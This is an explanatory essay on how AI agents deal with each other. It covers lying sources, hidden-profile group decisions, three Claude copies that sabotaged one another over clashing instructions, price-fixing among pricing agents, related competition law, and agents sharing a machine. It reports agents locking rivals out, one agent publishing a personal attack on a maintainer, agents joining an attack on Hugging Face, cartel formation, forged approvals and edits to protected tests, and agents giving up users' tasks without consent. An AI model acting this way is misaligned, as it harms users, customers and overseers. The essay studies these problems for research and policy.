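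Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies. The first trusted every scout and averaged all the reports, while the second ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models closed more of the gap between the first policy's performance and the second's. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, stayed near 85 per cent accuracy on the routing task, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

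This liar was fairly easy to catch. A scout that lies at a fixed rate gives the listener many chances to notice, whereas a swindler might tell the truth about small things for weeks and lie only about the large one. The listener also had three honest sources, while a buyer's agent often has only the dealer's agent to go on.

### Facts that only one member knows

In another experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts that the others didn't have, and these settled the question in favour of the better option. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

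Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option by majority in about 85 per cent of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model, so the margin of error is about five points either way, too small to explain the gap. The weaker groups did worse than a coin toss because their discussions reinforced the misleading facts they had in common.

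Groups of people do this too, as Garold Stasser and William Titus described in 1985 after asking students to choose between candidates for student president. People spend much of a discussion on what everyone already knows. Someone who knows a fact the others don't may never mention it, or may drop it when the others seem to agree. The agents in Anthropic's test failed even though they had no conflicting aims and so no reason to hide information. In a negotiation, agents would have such a reason.

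### Why more suspicion is not a general remedy

If a developer told every agent to act on a claim only when a second source confirms it, the agents would reject many of the lying scout's reports. But in the hidden-facts task, they would also reject the information the group needs, because no second source exists. If the developer told agents to believe everyone, they would use that information but also accept the scout's false reports. Anthropic concludes that a single level of suspicion can't fix both problems.

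Anthropic argued this from the design of the two tasks and did not test it by making the same model more or less suspicious. Mythos 5 did well at both tasks, so a capable model can apparently be both wary and open. More suspicion harms a group only when an agent states a decisive fact and the others reject it. If the agent never mentions the fact, the others' trust makes no difference. The voting results don't distinguish between these two failures.

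A better rule would depend on whether other sources could have known. Suppose a scout's reports are right 80 per cent of the time, and a second scout, who is right 90 per cent of the time, saw the same road and contradicts the first. If their errors are independent, the chance that the first scout is right falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent. If the second scout never saw the road, its silence is not evidence, and the chance stays at 80 per cent. This rule would distinguish the lying scout, who contradicted others who had looked, from the agent with a hidden fact, which knew something the others had had no chance to see.

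### Borrowing from courts and peer review

Human institutions make trust conditional in this way. Courts give less weight to testimony from someone with a stake in the result, but they can still accept the word of a single witness who has no stake. An agent could do the same if it knew what the speaker stood to gain, as the owner's agent does in the garage example. In practice it may not know, because a signed card can identify the company behind a recommendation without revealing that the company earns a commission on it.

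Cross-examiners test a story by asking for details and comparing the answers with other evidence. This works partly because people find it hard to keep a long lie consistent and because they fear punishment for perjury. An agent can reread its earlier answers before inventing the next one, so its consistency is weaker evidence of honesty than a person's. But asking questions takes an agent little effort, and it could put the same ones to every source it can find. Questions can also uncover facts when nobody is lying. In the hidden-facts task, one agent could have asked each of the others what they knew that nobody had mentioned.

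In peer review, people judge claims they didn't make. Anthropic used a version of it when 45 agents searched for software vulnerabilities, reviewed each other's findings and left the final decision to a separate arbiter. Reviewers are most useful when they reach their own view before hearing anyone else's, but agents built on one model may miss the same errors.

In 1,908 trials with one model, Liu tested whether the model was more likely to adopt a claim if it received the claim before answering. When the model had little means of checking, it adopted a false claim in 54.2 per cent of cases if the claim came first, but in 31.6 per cent if it had already committed to an answer. Liu treats these results as exploratory because the trials failed a planned check on how the model used its tools, and the prompts also differed in length. Liu's proposed Embassy Protocol would still make agents record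 their own judgment before they open the sender's conclusion.

Being able to check claims made a much bigger difference. When the model could verify claims fully, it adopted the false one in only 4.2 per cent of cases, even though the false claim still came first. Access to accident records would probably help the buyer of the sedan more than an agent that is good at spotting lies.

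## Three agents given incompatible instructions

Agents sometimes have to judge each other before exchanging any messages. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth machine that all three could control. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. The experiment ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

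### From a wrong guess to sabotage

The three instructions could not all succeed, so each agent soon found something undoing its work. Agents of every model quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. A programmer might instead suspect a fault, or a colleague with other orders, and ask around. But people make the agents' mistake too. Kenneth Dodge found in 1980 that aggressive boys tended to see hostile intent in an accident whose cause was unclear.

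The agents then began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised their own code to protect it. Some saw the harm in this beforehand. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that locking the others out was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless struggle that would make the program unusable.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

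- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to end the conflict, for example by standing down.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on after four hours.

In many of the truces, agents apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their harmful programs, explained how their instructions clashed and asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly".

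Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

### Why the truces are weak evidence of cooperation

In some of the episodes counted as truces with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. The results may therefore overstate how much better stronger models cooperate. If a Rust agent locked out the other two after ten minutes, let them back in an hour later and agreed with them to wait for a human, the episode would count as a success. A mild quarrel that lasted four hours would count as a failure, even if it did less damage.

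Such a truce may not be entirely voluntary either. Courts generally won't enforce a contract that someone signed under duress, and an agent that has just regained its access has reason to fear losing it again. But the agent that let the others back in had already won, and a ruthless one would have kept them locked out.

Since every model turned to sabotage, the truce rate mainly measures how well agents end a fight rather than how likely they are to start one. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner. To compare models fairly, researchers would also need to know how often agents avoided sabotage altogether and how much damage they did before stopping.

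### What may have helped agents stop

Anthropic suspects that agents need two things to settle a conflict by themselves. The first is to consider what the others are thinking and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating. The agents that made peace recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile.

The second is the judgement to stop when a situation is unclear, and either defer to a human or resolve the conflict another way. This is hard to combine with autonomy, because developers also want agents to overcome obstacles without help. Persistence is useful when a tool breaks, but harmful when the obstacle is another agent doing its job.

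Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately. Researchers could do this by telling half the agents at the start that two others have different instructions. If those agents didn't fight, the main cause would be a lack of information. If they still fought, the second explanation would look stronger.

### How people settle conflicting orders

Human organisations have several ways to deal with conflicting orders, and the experiment offered the agents very few of them.

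When two managers want different things, an employee can ask someone above both to choose. Many of the agents wrote requests for help, but Anthropic describes no human who answered during an episode.

An organisation can also put one person in charge in advance, but none of the three agents had authority over the others. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. In some groups it named one agent "CEO" and told the rest to take assignments from it, but this made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, argues that this CEO had the title but no power to cancel work or control a budget. A human manager can usually do both. The game groups also had a common goal, so they are only a rough guide to how a CEO would handle conflicting goals.

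Property boundaries prevent many disputes. For example, a programmer can work on a private copy of the code, and only certain people can approve changes to the shared version. The migrating agents had no such boundary, because each had enough control over the shared machine to lock the others out. Separate copies would have let all three finish their versions, leaving only the choice of which to use.

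In the game experiment, some agents set their own boundaries. A group of 80 agents using Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 sets of changes, and a group of 80 using Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few became part of the game, often because they conflicted. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the agents using Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate and also did a good deal of work on shared files. Boundaries can therefore prevent conflict, but they can also greatly reduce collaboration.

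They also don't stop an agent from pressuring whoever controls access. Anthropic (2026) recounts on its Alignment Science Blog how a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to try to force them to accept the code.

A mediator helps the parties reach their own agreement but can't impose one. The migrating agents had no mediator and had to find each other and negotiate through notes and files. Even a simple mediator could have corrected the mistake that started the fighting by telling each agent that the others had legitimate instructions. It could have done this without passing on everything it knew, which would matter to agents with confidential aims. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) proposes a framework for such agents that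 compares negotiation, mediation and fixed procedures on a power grid.

The experiment provided no arbitrator, but in several Mythos 5 episodes the agents used performance tests as a substitute. They built a version in each language, tested them all and agreed to keep the winner. In one case the Rust agent suggested the tests because it expected Rust to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up their migrations.

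Human arbitration has two safeguards that this contest lacked. The parties normally choose an arbitrator with no stake in the result, whereas here a contestant helped choose the test. A lawyer also generally can't settle a case without the client's consent, but the losing agents gave up their assignments without asking their users. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that the truce succeeded but two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for.

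### Whether a rule to ask a human would be enough

The simplest remedy would be to tell every agent to ask a human when its instructions conflict with another agent's. The experiment didn't test this, and it may not work, because the agents at first thought they were under attack and didn't see that their instructions conflicted. An agent willing to follow the rule could still fight for an hour before realising that it applied.

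A better rule would be to ask before shutting down someone else's program or removing their access. An agent could follow this rule without knowing why its work was disappearing. The rule would probably have prevented most of the serious sabotage, though agents could still have overwritten each other's work.

It also matters which human the agent asks. If the three agents had asked three different users, each user might reasonably have told their agent to carry on, since none knew about the other two. The agents need to ask someone who can see all three instructions and choose between them. Within a company, that could be a manager or the person responsible for the server. Between two separate companies, a court may be the only body that can do this.

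Agents must also be able to tell a real superior from an impostor. In a study by Bau Lab (2026), researchers impersonated the owners of six agents that had email, chat accounts and unrestricted use of a computer. They recorded ten security vulnerabilities and six cases in which agents behaved safely. In a dispute like the one over the migration, an agent could forge a manager's approval, so approval should come through a channel the agents can't write to.

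Different models may also apply the same rule differently. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave agents software repairs that they couldn't complete without changing a protected test file. Zhang varied what the agents heard about their peers, how the instructions were worded and whether a forged message authorised the change. Claude Fable 5.1 paid most attention to the limits of its task and where a message came from. Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated such messages as a security issue. GPT-5.6 Sol largely ignored the example of other agents but gave more weight to apparent orders from above. A forged approval might therefore work better on one company's model than on another's.

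### Different aims or only different instructions

The three agents came from the same model, and their instructions differed in little more than the name of a programming language. Nothing suggests that any of them had a lasting preference for Rust. Human programmers in a dispute like this might also disagree about which language is better, or worry about their careers. The agents fought only because their assignments conflicted.

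This makes the experiment partly a test of how single-mindedly agents follow instructions. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks an agent to buy shoes and cares about the size and price too, even without mentioning them. Similarly, someone who asks for a program in Rust presumably doesn't want the agent to attack a colleague's work. In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had sometimes shown "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Such recklessness could explain the sabotage without any real rivalry between the agents.

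The contests suggest, however, that the agents were not entirely single-minded. Suppose that half of all fights end with no agent completing its migration, and that otherwise each agent is equally likely to win. An agent that cares only about its own language then has a one-in-six chance if it fights. A fair contest raises this to one in three, so even a single-minded agent should agree to one. But if it lost, it would do better to start fighting again than to keep its word. The Go and TypeScript agents conceded instead. They may have valued a working program or felt bound by the agreement, or they may just have expected to lose another fight.

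A control experiment could help separate persistence from rivalry by replacing two of the agents with a simple timer that restores the old program every ten minutes. If the remaining agent fought the timer just as hard, the original result would have less to do with how agents treat each other. An agent's response to learning that the obstacle was another agent would then be more informative.

### Other models and other owners

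Copies of one model may resolve conflicts more easily because they reason alike. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) applies this idea to agents that want the same destination on a grid. Each agent separately names the one that should have it, knowing that the others are identical models. If they all name the same agent, the conflict is resolved. If not, they wait one step and try once more with the list of candidates in reverse order. The migrating agents started without such knowledge of the others, and had to discover them before they could reason about them.

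Similarity can also make a conflict worse, because identical agents may all escalate at once. Mixing models would reduce that risk but add the risk that one agent blocks a truce, which all three must accept. An agent that accepted only half the time would limit the truce rate to about 50 per cent, however willing the other two were. All the agents in Anthropic's experiment were Claude models, so a company can't use the 98 per cent figure to predict what will happen when its agents meet someone else's.

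What counts as a good result depends on whose interests the agents represent. If the three users worked for one company, they might all be content with a working program in any language, and giving way would do the company little harm. If they were competitors, an agent that gave way to be agreeable would be failing its client. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that developers have mostly trained and tested agents to serve the person they are talking to, and have largely neglected the job of defending an absent principal against that person.

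Training agents to hold their ground has risks, and so does training them to give way. Anderson describes both in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation. During the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, some OpenAI agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were taking part. An agent that readily drops its own task to avoid conflict might also join a group in causing harm. But when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in a simulated business competition. Anthropic left this training and some business-specific training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

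## Pricing agents that collude

An agreement between competing sellers can harm everyone outside it, unlike a truce between agents fighting over a shared program, which is usually good. If the agents for four shops agree to charge $15 for a lamp that costs the shops $10, the owners all gain and every customer pays more. This is collusion, in which competitors act together, by agreement or by tacit adjustment, to keep prices above the competitive level. The agents may be doing what the owners want, so making them more loyal or better at cooperating would not protect the customers.

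### Why competitors undercut each other, and when they stop

Economists often study pricing with a model named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Several sellers with the same costs set prices simultaneously for identical goods, and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose a lamp costs each shop $10 and every shop charges $15. A shop that drops its price to $14.99 gets all the customers, which gives the others a reason to charge $14.98, and so on until the price is practically $10. That price is the equilibrium, even with only two sellers.

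Repetition can sustain a higher price, because sellers can punish whoever undercuts them. Suppose *n* equal sellers charge the same high price and share a total profit of Π each round. They see every price, and if anyone undercuts, they all charge cost for ever after. With a discount factor of *d*, staying in the cartel is worth

(Π/*n*)(1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = Π/[*n*(1 − *d*)]

A seller that undercuts by a cent gets almost all of the joint profit Π for one round and nothing afterwards. Colluding is therefore at least as profitable if Π/[*n*(1 − *d*)] ≥ Π, which means the discount factor *d* must be at least 1 − 1/*n*. That minimum is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. It rises with the number of sellers because undercutting multiplies a seller's profit for that round by almost *n*.

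Human cartels should also weaken as they grow because more people have to agree on a price, more of them could confess, and a secret discount is harder to notice. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how poor monitoring raises the patience that two sellers need to collude. By the same reasoning, *n* equal sellers who notice cheating with probability ρ need patience *d* ≥ (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1 + ρ). If they notice cheating only half the time, three sellers need 0.80 and eight need 0.93. In laboratory markets, Steffen Huck and colleagues (2004) found that pairs of people sometimes colluded but groups of four or more did not.

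A lack of patience is unlikely to stop pricing software from colluding. If a year's delay makes profit worth 10 per cent less, a seller that changes its price daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997, high enough to sustain a cartel of more than 3,000 sellers. But the formula only shows when collusion is possible. Charging cost in every round is also an equilibrium, and Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory doesn't predict which outcome sellers will reach.

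### Agents with a private channel

In 2026 Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a Bertrand pricing game. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in round 1 that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

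Human experience suggests that eight members should have found it harder to collude than a smaller group would. But agents can message seven rivals almost as easily as two, and copies of one model tend to favour the same plan.

Anthropic also removed every direct channel, and the agents then matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than explicit price floors. Identical sellers also charge the same price when they compete, because they all end up near cost, whereas competition wouldn't lead them to set a shared floor. The price level would settle whether the matching was collusion, but Anthropic didn't publish it or say how many games it ran.

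Agents can also agree on a price and then cheat. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of its business simulations, against 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. In a later simulation, three models ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 also broke agreements, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. But each model's goal was to make more money than the others, which is a stronger reason to cheat than most firms have, because a firm that only wants profit can be content with an equal share of a large total profit.

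### High prices without a word

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the best-known evidence that pricing programs can collude without sending each other messages. Their programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much profit each price will bring in each situation. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts.

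Later work has cast doubt on how generally pricing algorithms learn to collude. Bichler and colleagues tested every pairing of seven standard learning algorithms as sellers of identical goods, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds. A firm could also hardly wait that long for its algorithm to learn. Language models avoid this delay because they can set sensible prices from the start.

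Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents compete on price for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits but could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The two products differed slightly, so the seller with the higher price still kept some customers. This put the competitive price at $1.47, above the $1 cost. A single owner of both firms would have charged $1.92.

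Both versions of the instructions led to prices above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, the agents made nearly as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions mentioned instead that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was $1.69. Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and the average price was $1.79, still above the competitive level.

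The researchers also tested whether the agents' aim of avoiding price wars kept prices up. They went back to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. These effects are modest, but they show that such plans influenced the agents' prices.

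### Adding sellers and mixing models

Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion is harder in larger groups by running ten games at each group size with copies of an open DeepSeek model. They compared every price with the two-seller competitive price of $1.47. This comparison understates the overcharge in larger groups, because the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The last column corrects for this using the same demand formula.

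| Sellers | Competitive price | Price the agents reached | Rise above $1.47 | Rise above the competitive price for that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price. Groups of four took much longer to settle, and groups of five didn't settle within 1,000 rounds. This broadly fits the human pattern, but the five sellers still charged about 15 per cent too much. The agents' written reasoning shows growing worry about being undercut, which may explain the decline in collusion. Impatience doesn't explain it, because their instructions set a discount factor of 0.95, enough to sustain collusion among 20 sellers in the simple Bertrand market.

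Four sellers can earn much higher profits with other models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran four-seller markets with the cheapest models from four companies, 20 times for each combination. Lee measured how much of a monopolist's extra profit over the competitive level the sellers captured, so competition scores zero. Markets of Claude agents captured 79 per cent, Gemini 72 per cent and DeepSeek 24 per cent. GPT agents scored below zero because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

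Real competitors will often use different models. Lee found no significant difference on average between mixed and uniform markets, although mixing models might be expected to make tacit collusion harder. Two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92 per cent, more than either model did alone, while the agents in a market with one of each kind captured only 2 per cent. The 2 per cent result is promising for customers, but it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested.

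Gemini agents opened at $3.00 in every run and tended to keep prices high. When Claude and DeepSeek agents shared a market with them, they priced slightly lower, took more of the customers and earned more. An authority that pursued the seller that first raised the price could therefore miss the sellers that gained most.

The same model can also behave differently depending on how a firm uses it. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, agents that set a price every round from a full history of their rivals' prices could keep prices high even when they sold identical goods. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, chose how often to charge each possible price. When these agents faced each other, their prices moved towards the competitive level.

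### How much this says about real markets

These markets are much simpler than real ones. Demand hardly changes, no new competitor enters, and the same few sellers meet hundreds of times. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a 2026 proposal for regulation, acknowledges the objection that such tests may overstate the danger in markets with many firms or fast-changing conditions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, notes that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market.

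The best field evidence concerns older pricing software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. They had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted it. The study makes higher prices from pricing software a realistic concern, but it doesn't show how often language models would cause them. The laboratory studies are better evidence that sellers can overcharge without anyone intending it than of how much customers will lose.

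### What the law counts as an agreement

Competition law mostly forbids agreements between competitors, not high prices. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a "meeting of minds". A shopkeeper who sees a rival raise its price and independently does the same has broken no law. A rule against this would be hard to write, since a court can't sensibly order a shop to ignore its rivals' prices. Requiring an agreement also suited people, who usually have to talk to coordinate and who leave letters, emails and witnesses behind.

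The main American case on pricing software involves RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice objected that the program used confidential data from competing landlords. The two sides settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025) of the Associated Press.

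Glad, the department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, set out the main terms in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor oversees the company. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) adds that the software must stop using competitors' confidential information when it sets rents. The deal doesn't ban pricing algorithms, and because it is a settlement, no court decided whether RealPage had broken the law.

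American courts have disagreed about when rivals' use of the same software amounts to an agreement. In December 2024, a court in Seattle let a case go ahead against Yardi, another maker of rental software. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotel prices, mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged an agreement among the hotels. Glad treats whether the rivals agreed as the deciding question, regardless of whether they share a spreadsheet or a language model. If two firms feed confidential data into one model, each knowing that the data will shape the other's prices, prosecutors may see an agreement. Using the same model isn't enough by itself. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, nobody has yet tested in court how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, because a 2015 prosecution ended in a plea deal.

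Some states have gone further. An amendment to California's competition law, the Cartwright Act, took effect in January 2026. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's prices, and it makes such cases easier to bring.

European Union law reaches slightly further than the Sherman Act. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms may still adapt independently to what their rivals do. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system messaged travel agencies about a cap on online discounts and then built the cap into the software. The EU's Court of Justice held that a national court could presume that agencies aware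 of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had distanced themselves, for example by objecting. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't escape liability just because an algorithm set its prices.

Under either legal system, the price floors that Anthropic's agents negotiated would look like an ordinary cartel if the law treated the agents' messages as their owners' own. Neither system has settled that question of liability for autonomous agents. Matching prices through a public board would probably be legal, even if customers paid just as much.

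Glad expects software to make cartels easier to prove, because every query and change of settings leaves a record. That is likely when agents exchange messages, but otherwise the records contain only each agent's reasoning, which isn't an agreement with a rival even if it mentions collusion. In Lee's experiment, Claude and Gemini agents used words such as "collude" or "collusion" in more than a fifth of their notes to themselves.

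### Remedies and the evidence for them

A firm could tell its agent not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, the average price between two patient agents fell from $2.31 to $1.04. This was far below the competitive price of $1.47, so the agents gave up even the profit they could have earned by competing. Firms would have little reason to keep such an instruction, and a regulator would struggle to check that they had. The instruction may also fail in other settings. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested agents that chose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, external enforcement reduced collusion among these agents, but an instruction not to collude did not. Enforcement seems more dependable, though someone has to detect the collusion first.

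Blocking private messages should make explicit cartels harder to form. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an auction experiment in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. But blocking messages would do little about agents that respond to public prices. Hiding those prices from sellers can help, at least in the laboratory. In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues with two DeepSeek agents, the overcharge fell from 22 to 7 per cent when one agent couldn't see the other's past prices. With GPT-5-mini, it fell only from 57 to 42 per cent. Hiding public prices would also make it harder for customers to compare shops, a trade-off the RealPage settlement avoids by restricting confidential data.

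Encouraging firms to use different software does not reliably prevent collusion. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented stable collusion in Keppo and colleagues' tests, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely lowered prices. In Lee's experiment, sellers made more profit in markets that mixed Gemini and Claude than in markets with either model alone. Having more sellers did reduce collusion in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, which supports the old policy of blocking mergers that leave only two or three competitors.

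Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that reading the agents' reasoning isn't a sufficient safeguard for regulators. The model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour still charged more than the competitive price.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes requiring agents to pass a certification test before they make market decisions. The test would have to measure prices under the same mix of models, information and instructions that the agent will meet in use. An agent that passed when tested with copies of itself could still overcharge alongside another company's model, and a firm could change the agent's behaviour after the test by rewriting a sentence of its instructions.

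Marketplaces could also make undercutting more rewarding. Justin Johnson and colleagues showed in 2023 that an online marketplace can disrupt collusion between Q-learning sellers by steering customers towards those who charge less. The marketplace can do this without proving that the sellers agreed to collude, but it may have little reason to if it earns a percentage of every sale. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with language models, which might learn to take turns charging the lowest price.

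## Agents that share resources and make their own rules

Colluding sellers make rules that benefit themselves at their customers' expense. People also make rules to protect things they all depend on, such as a fishery or an irrigation canal. AI agents are starting to share resources too, including computers, code and services that accept a limited number of requests at once.

### How communities look after what they share

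A common-pool resource is hard to keep people away from, and whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that users tend to ruin such a resource, because each one keeps the whole benefit of taking more and bears only part of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had avoided this. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) drew on irrigation districts, inshore fisheries, alpine pastures and forests. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that many of these arrangements had lasted for centuries.

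Ostrom identified eight design principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share. Five of them matter most for AI agents:

- Clear boundaries: everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
- Monitoring: somebody watches both the resource and the people using it.
- Graduated sanctions: a small offence brings a small penalty, and serious ones bring larger penalties.
- Cheap dispute resolution: users can settle a quarrel quickly and at little cost.
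- A say in the rules: the people who live under the rules can help change them.

Mild penalties can deter cheating when monitoring is good. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) sets out a simple model in which a rule deters cheating if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what the cheat would gain. Suppose a farmer gains $20 by taking extra water. The fine has to be more than $40 if the neighbours notice half the time, but $23 is enough if they notice nine times out of ten.

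People in the communities Ostrom studied mostly lived near each other and expected to keep meeting for years. They remembered who had cheated, and they differed in their habits and needs. AI agents may never meet again, may remember nothing and may all run on the same model.

### Five coding agents and one machine

In October 2026, *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues) tested whether agents would develop rules for a shared computer. Five agents each had to rebuild a different program from only its executable file and its documentation. They could find out what the original program did only by running it. All five had to run the originals and test their own code on the same machine, which only one agent could use at a time. In the basic version, each agent had 1,000 credits to bid with and up to four tasks in a row, with a deadline of 25 minutes per task that included time spent waiting for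 the machine.

To request a slot, an agent stated its preferred place in the queue, how long it needed, how many credits it would pay, and its reasons. It could then send private messages to the others. Finally, every agent voted on the order and length of the slots, and a scheduler combined the votes. The instructions made bids the main basis for deciding but left the agents to work out everything else.

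Kumar and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 records of agents' behaviour and sorted the behaviour into 21 categories. Thirteen are bargaining tactics, such as returning favours, forming coalitions, making excuses that nobody can check, and telling two rivals different things. The other eight concern rules and procedures, such as letting the shortest job go first. The table shows how often some of these categories appeared during the first task, as a percentage of negotiating rounds.

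| Behaviour | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning favours | 19% | 13% | 18% | 0% |
| Forming a coalition | 14% | 10% | 27% | 0% |
| Protecting a reputation | 30% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Making or citing a new rule | 19% | 7% | 5% | 0% |
| Shortest job first | 44% | 32% | 26% | 14% |
| Nearest deadline first | 3% | 30% | 18% | 2% |
| First come, first served | 6% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

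The last three rules are standard ways to run a queue and were surely in the models' training data. Kumar and colleagues count something as an institution only if the agents devised it themselves and it lasted beyond the round they made it in. One agent proposed breaking ties by task number, because every agent could work out the order without consulting the others. Another later cited this as the established rule. Some pairs agreed to take turns at the front of the queue, much as bidders in a cartel take turns winning contracts.

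GLM-5.3 agents returned favours in 18 per cent of rounds and formed coalitions in 27 per cent, but did neither when they couldn't remember earlier rounds. Theories of human reputation would predict this, since a favour nobody remembers is unlikely to bring anything in return. GPT-5.6 Luna showed none of this behaviour even at a higher reasoning setting, so memory alone isn't enough to produce it.

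The arrangements also weakened over a run, as agents relied less on favours and coalitions and more on outbidding each other. The median winning bid among GLM-5.3 agents rose from 350 credits in the first quarter of a run to 625 in the last. The experiment may have encouraged this, because agents wrote a report after each task and tended to drop any strategy that hadn't helped them finish the task.

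Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the rules helped. No agent completed a program during the first task, so completion rates can't show a difference. A better test would compare the agents' missed deadlines and progress with those under a central scheduler. With three of the four models that formed coalitions, a coalition shut out another agent in between 2 and 6 per cent of rounds. And when an agent gave up a good slot to keep a promise to another agent, its user lost out without having agreed to the promise.

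Agents have also made rules for shared resources outside such experiments. Kumar and colleagues recount that, before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. The agents invented labels such as HOLD and VETO to control shared files, and reminded each other of earlier commitments.

### Rules that agents state and rules that they follow

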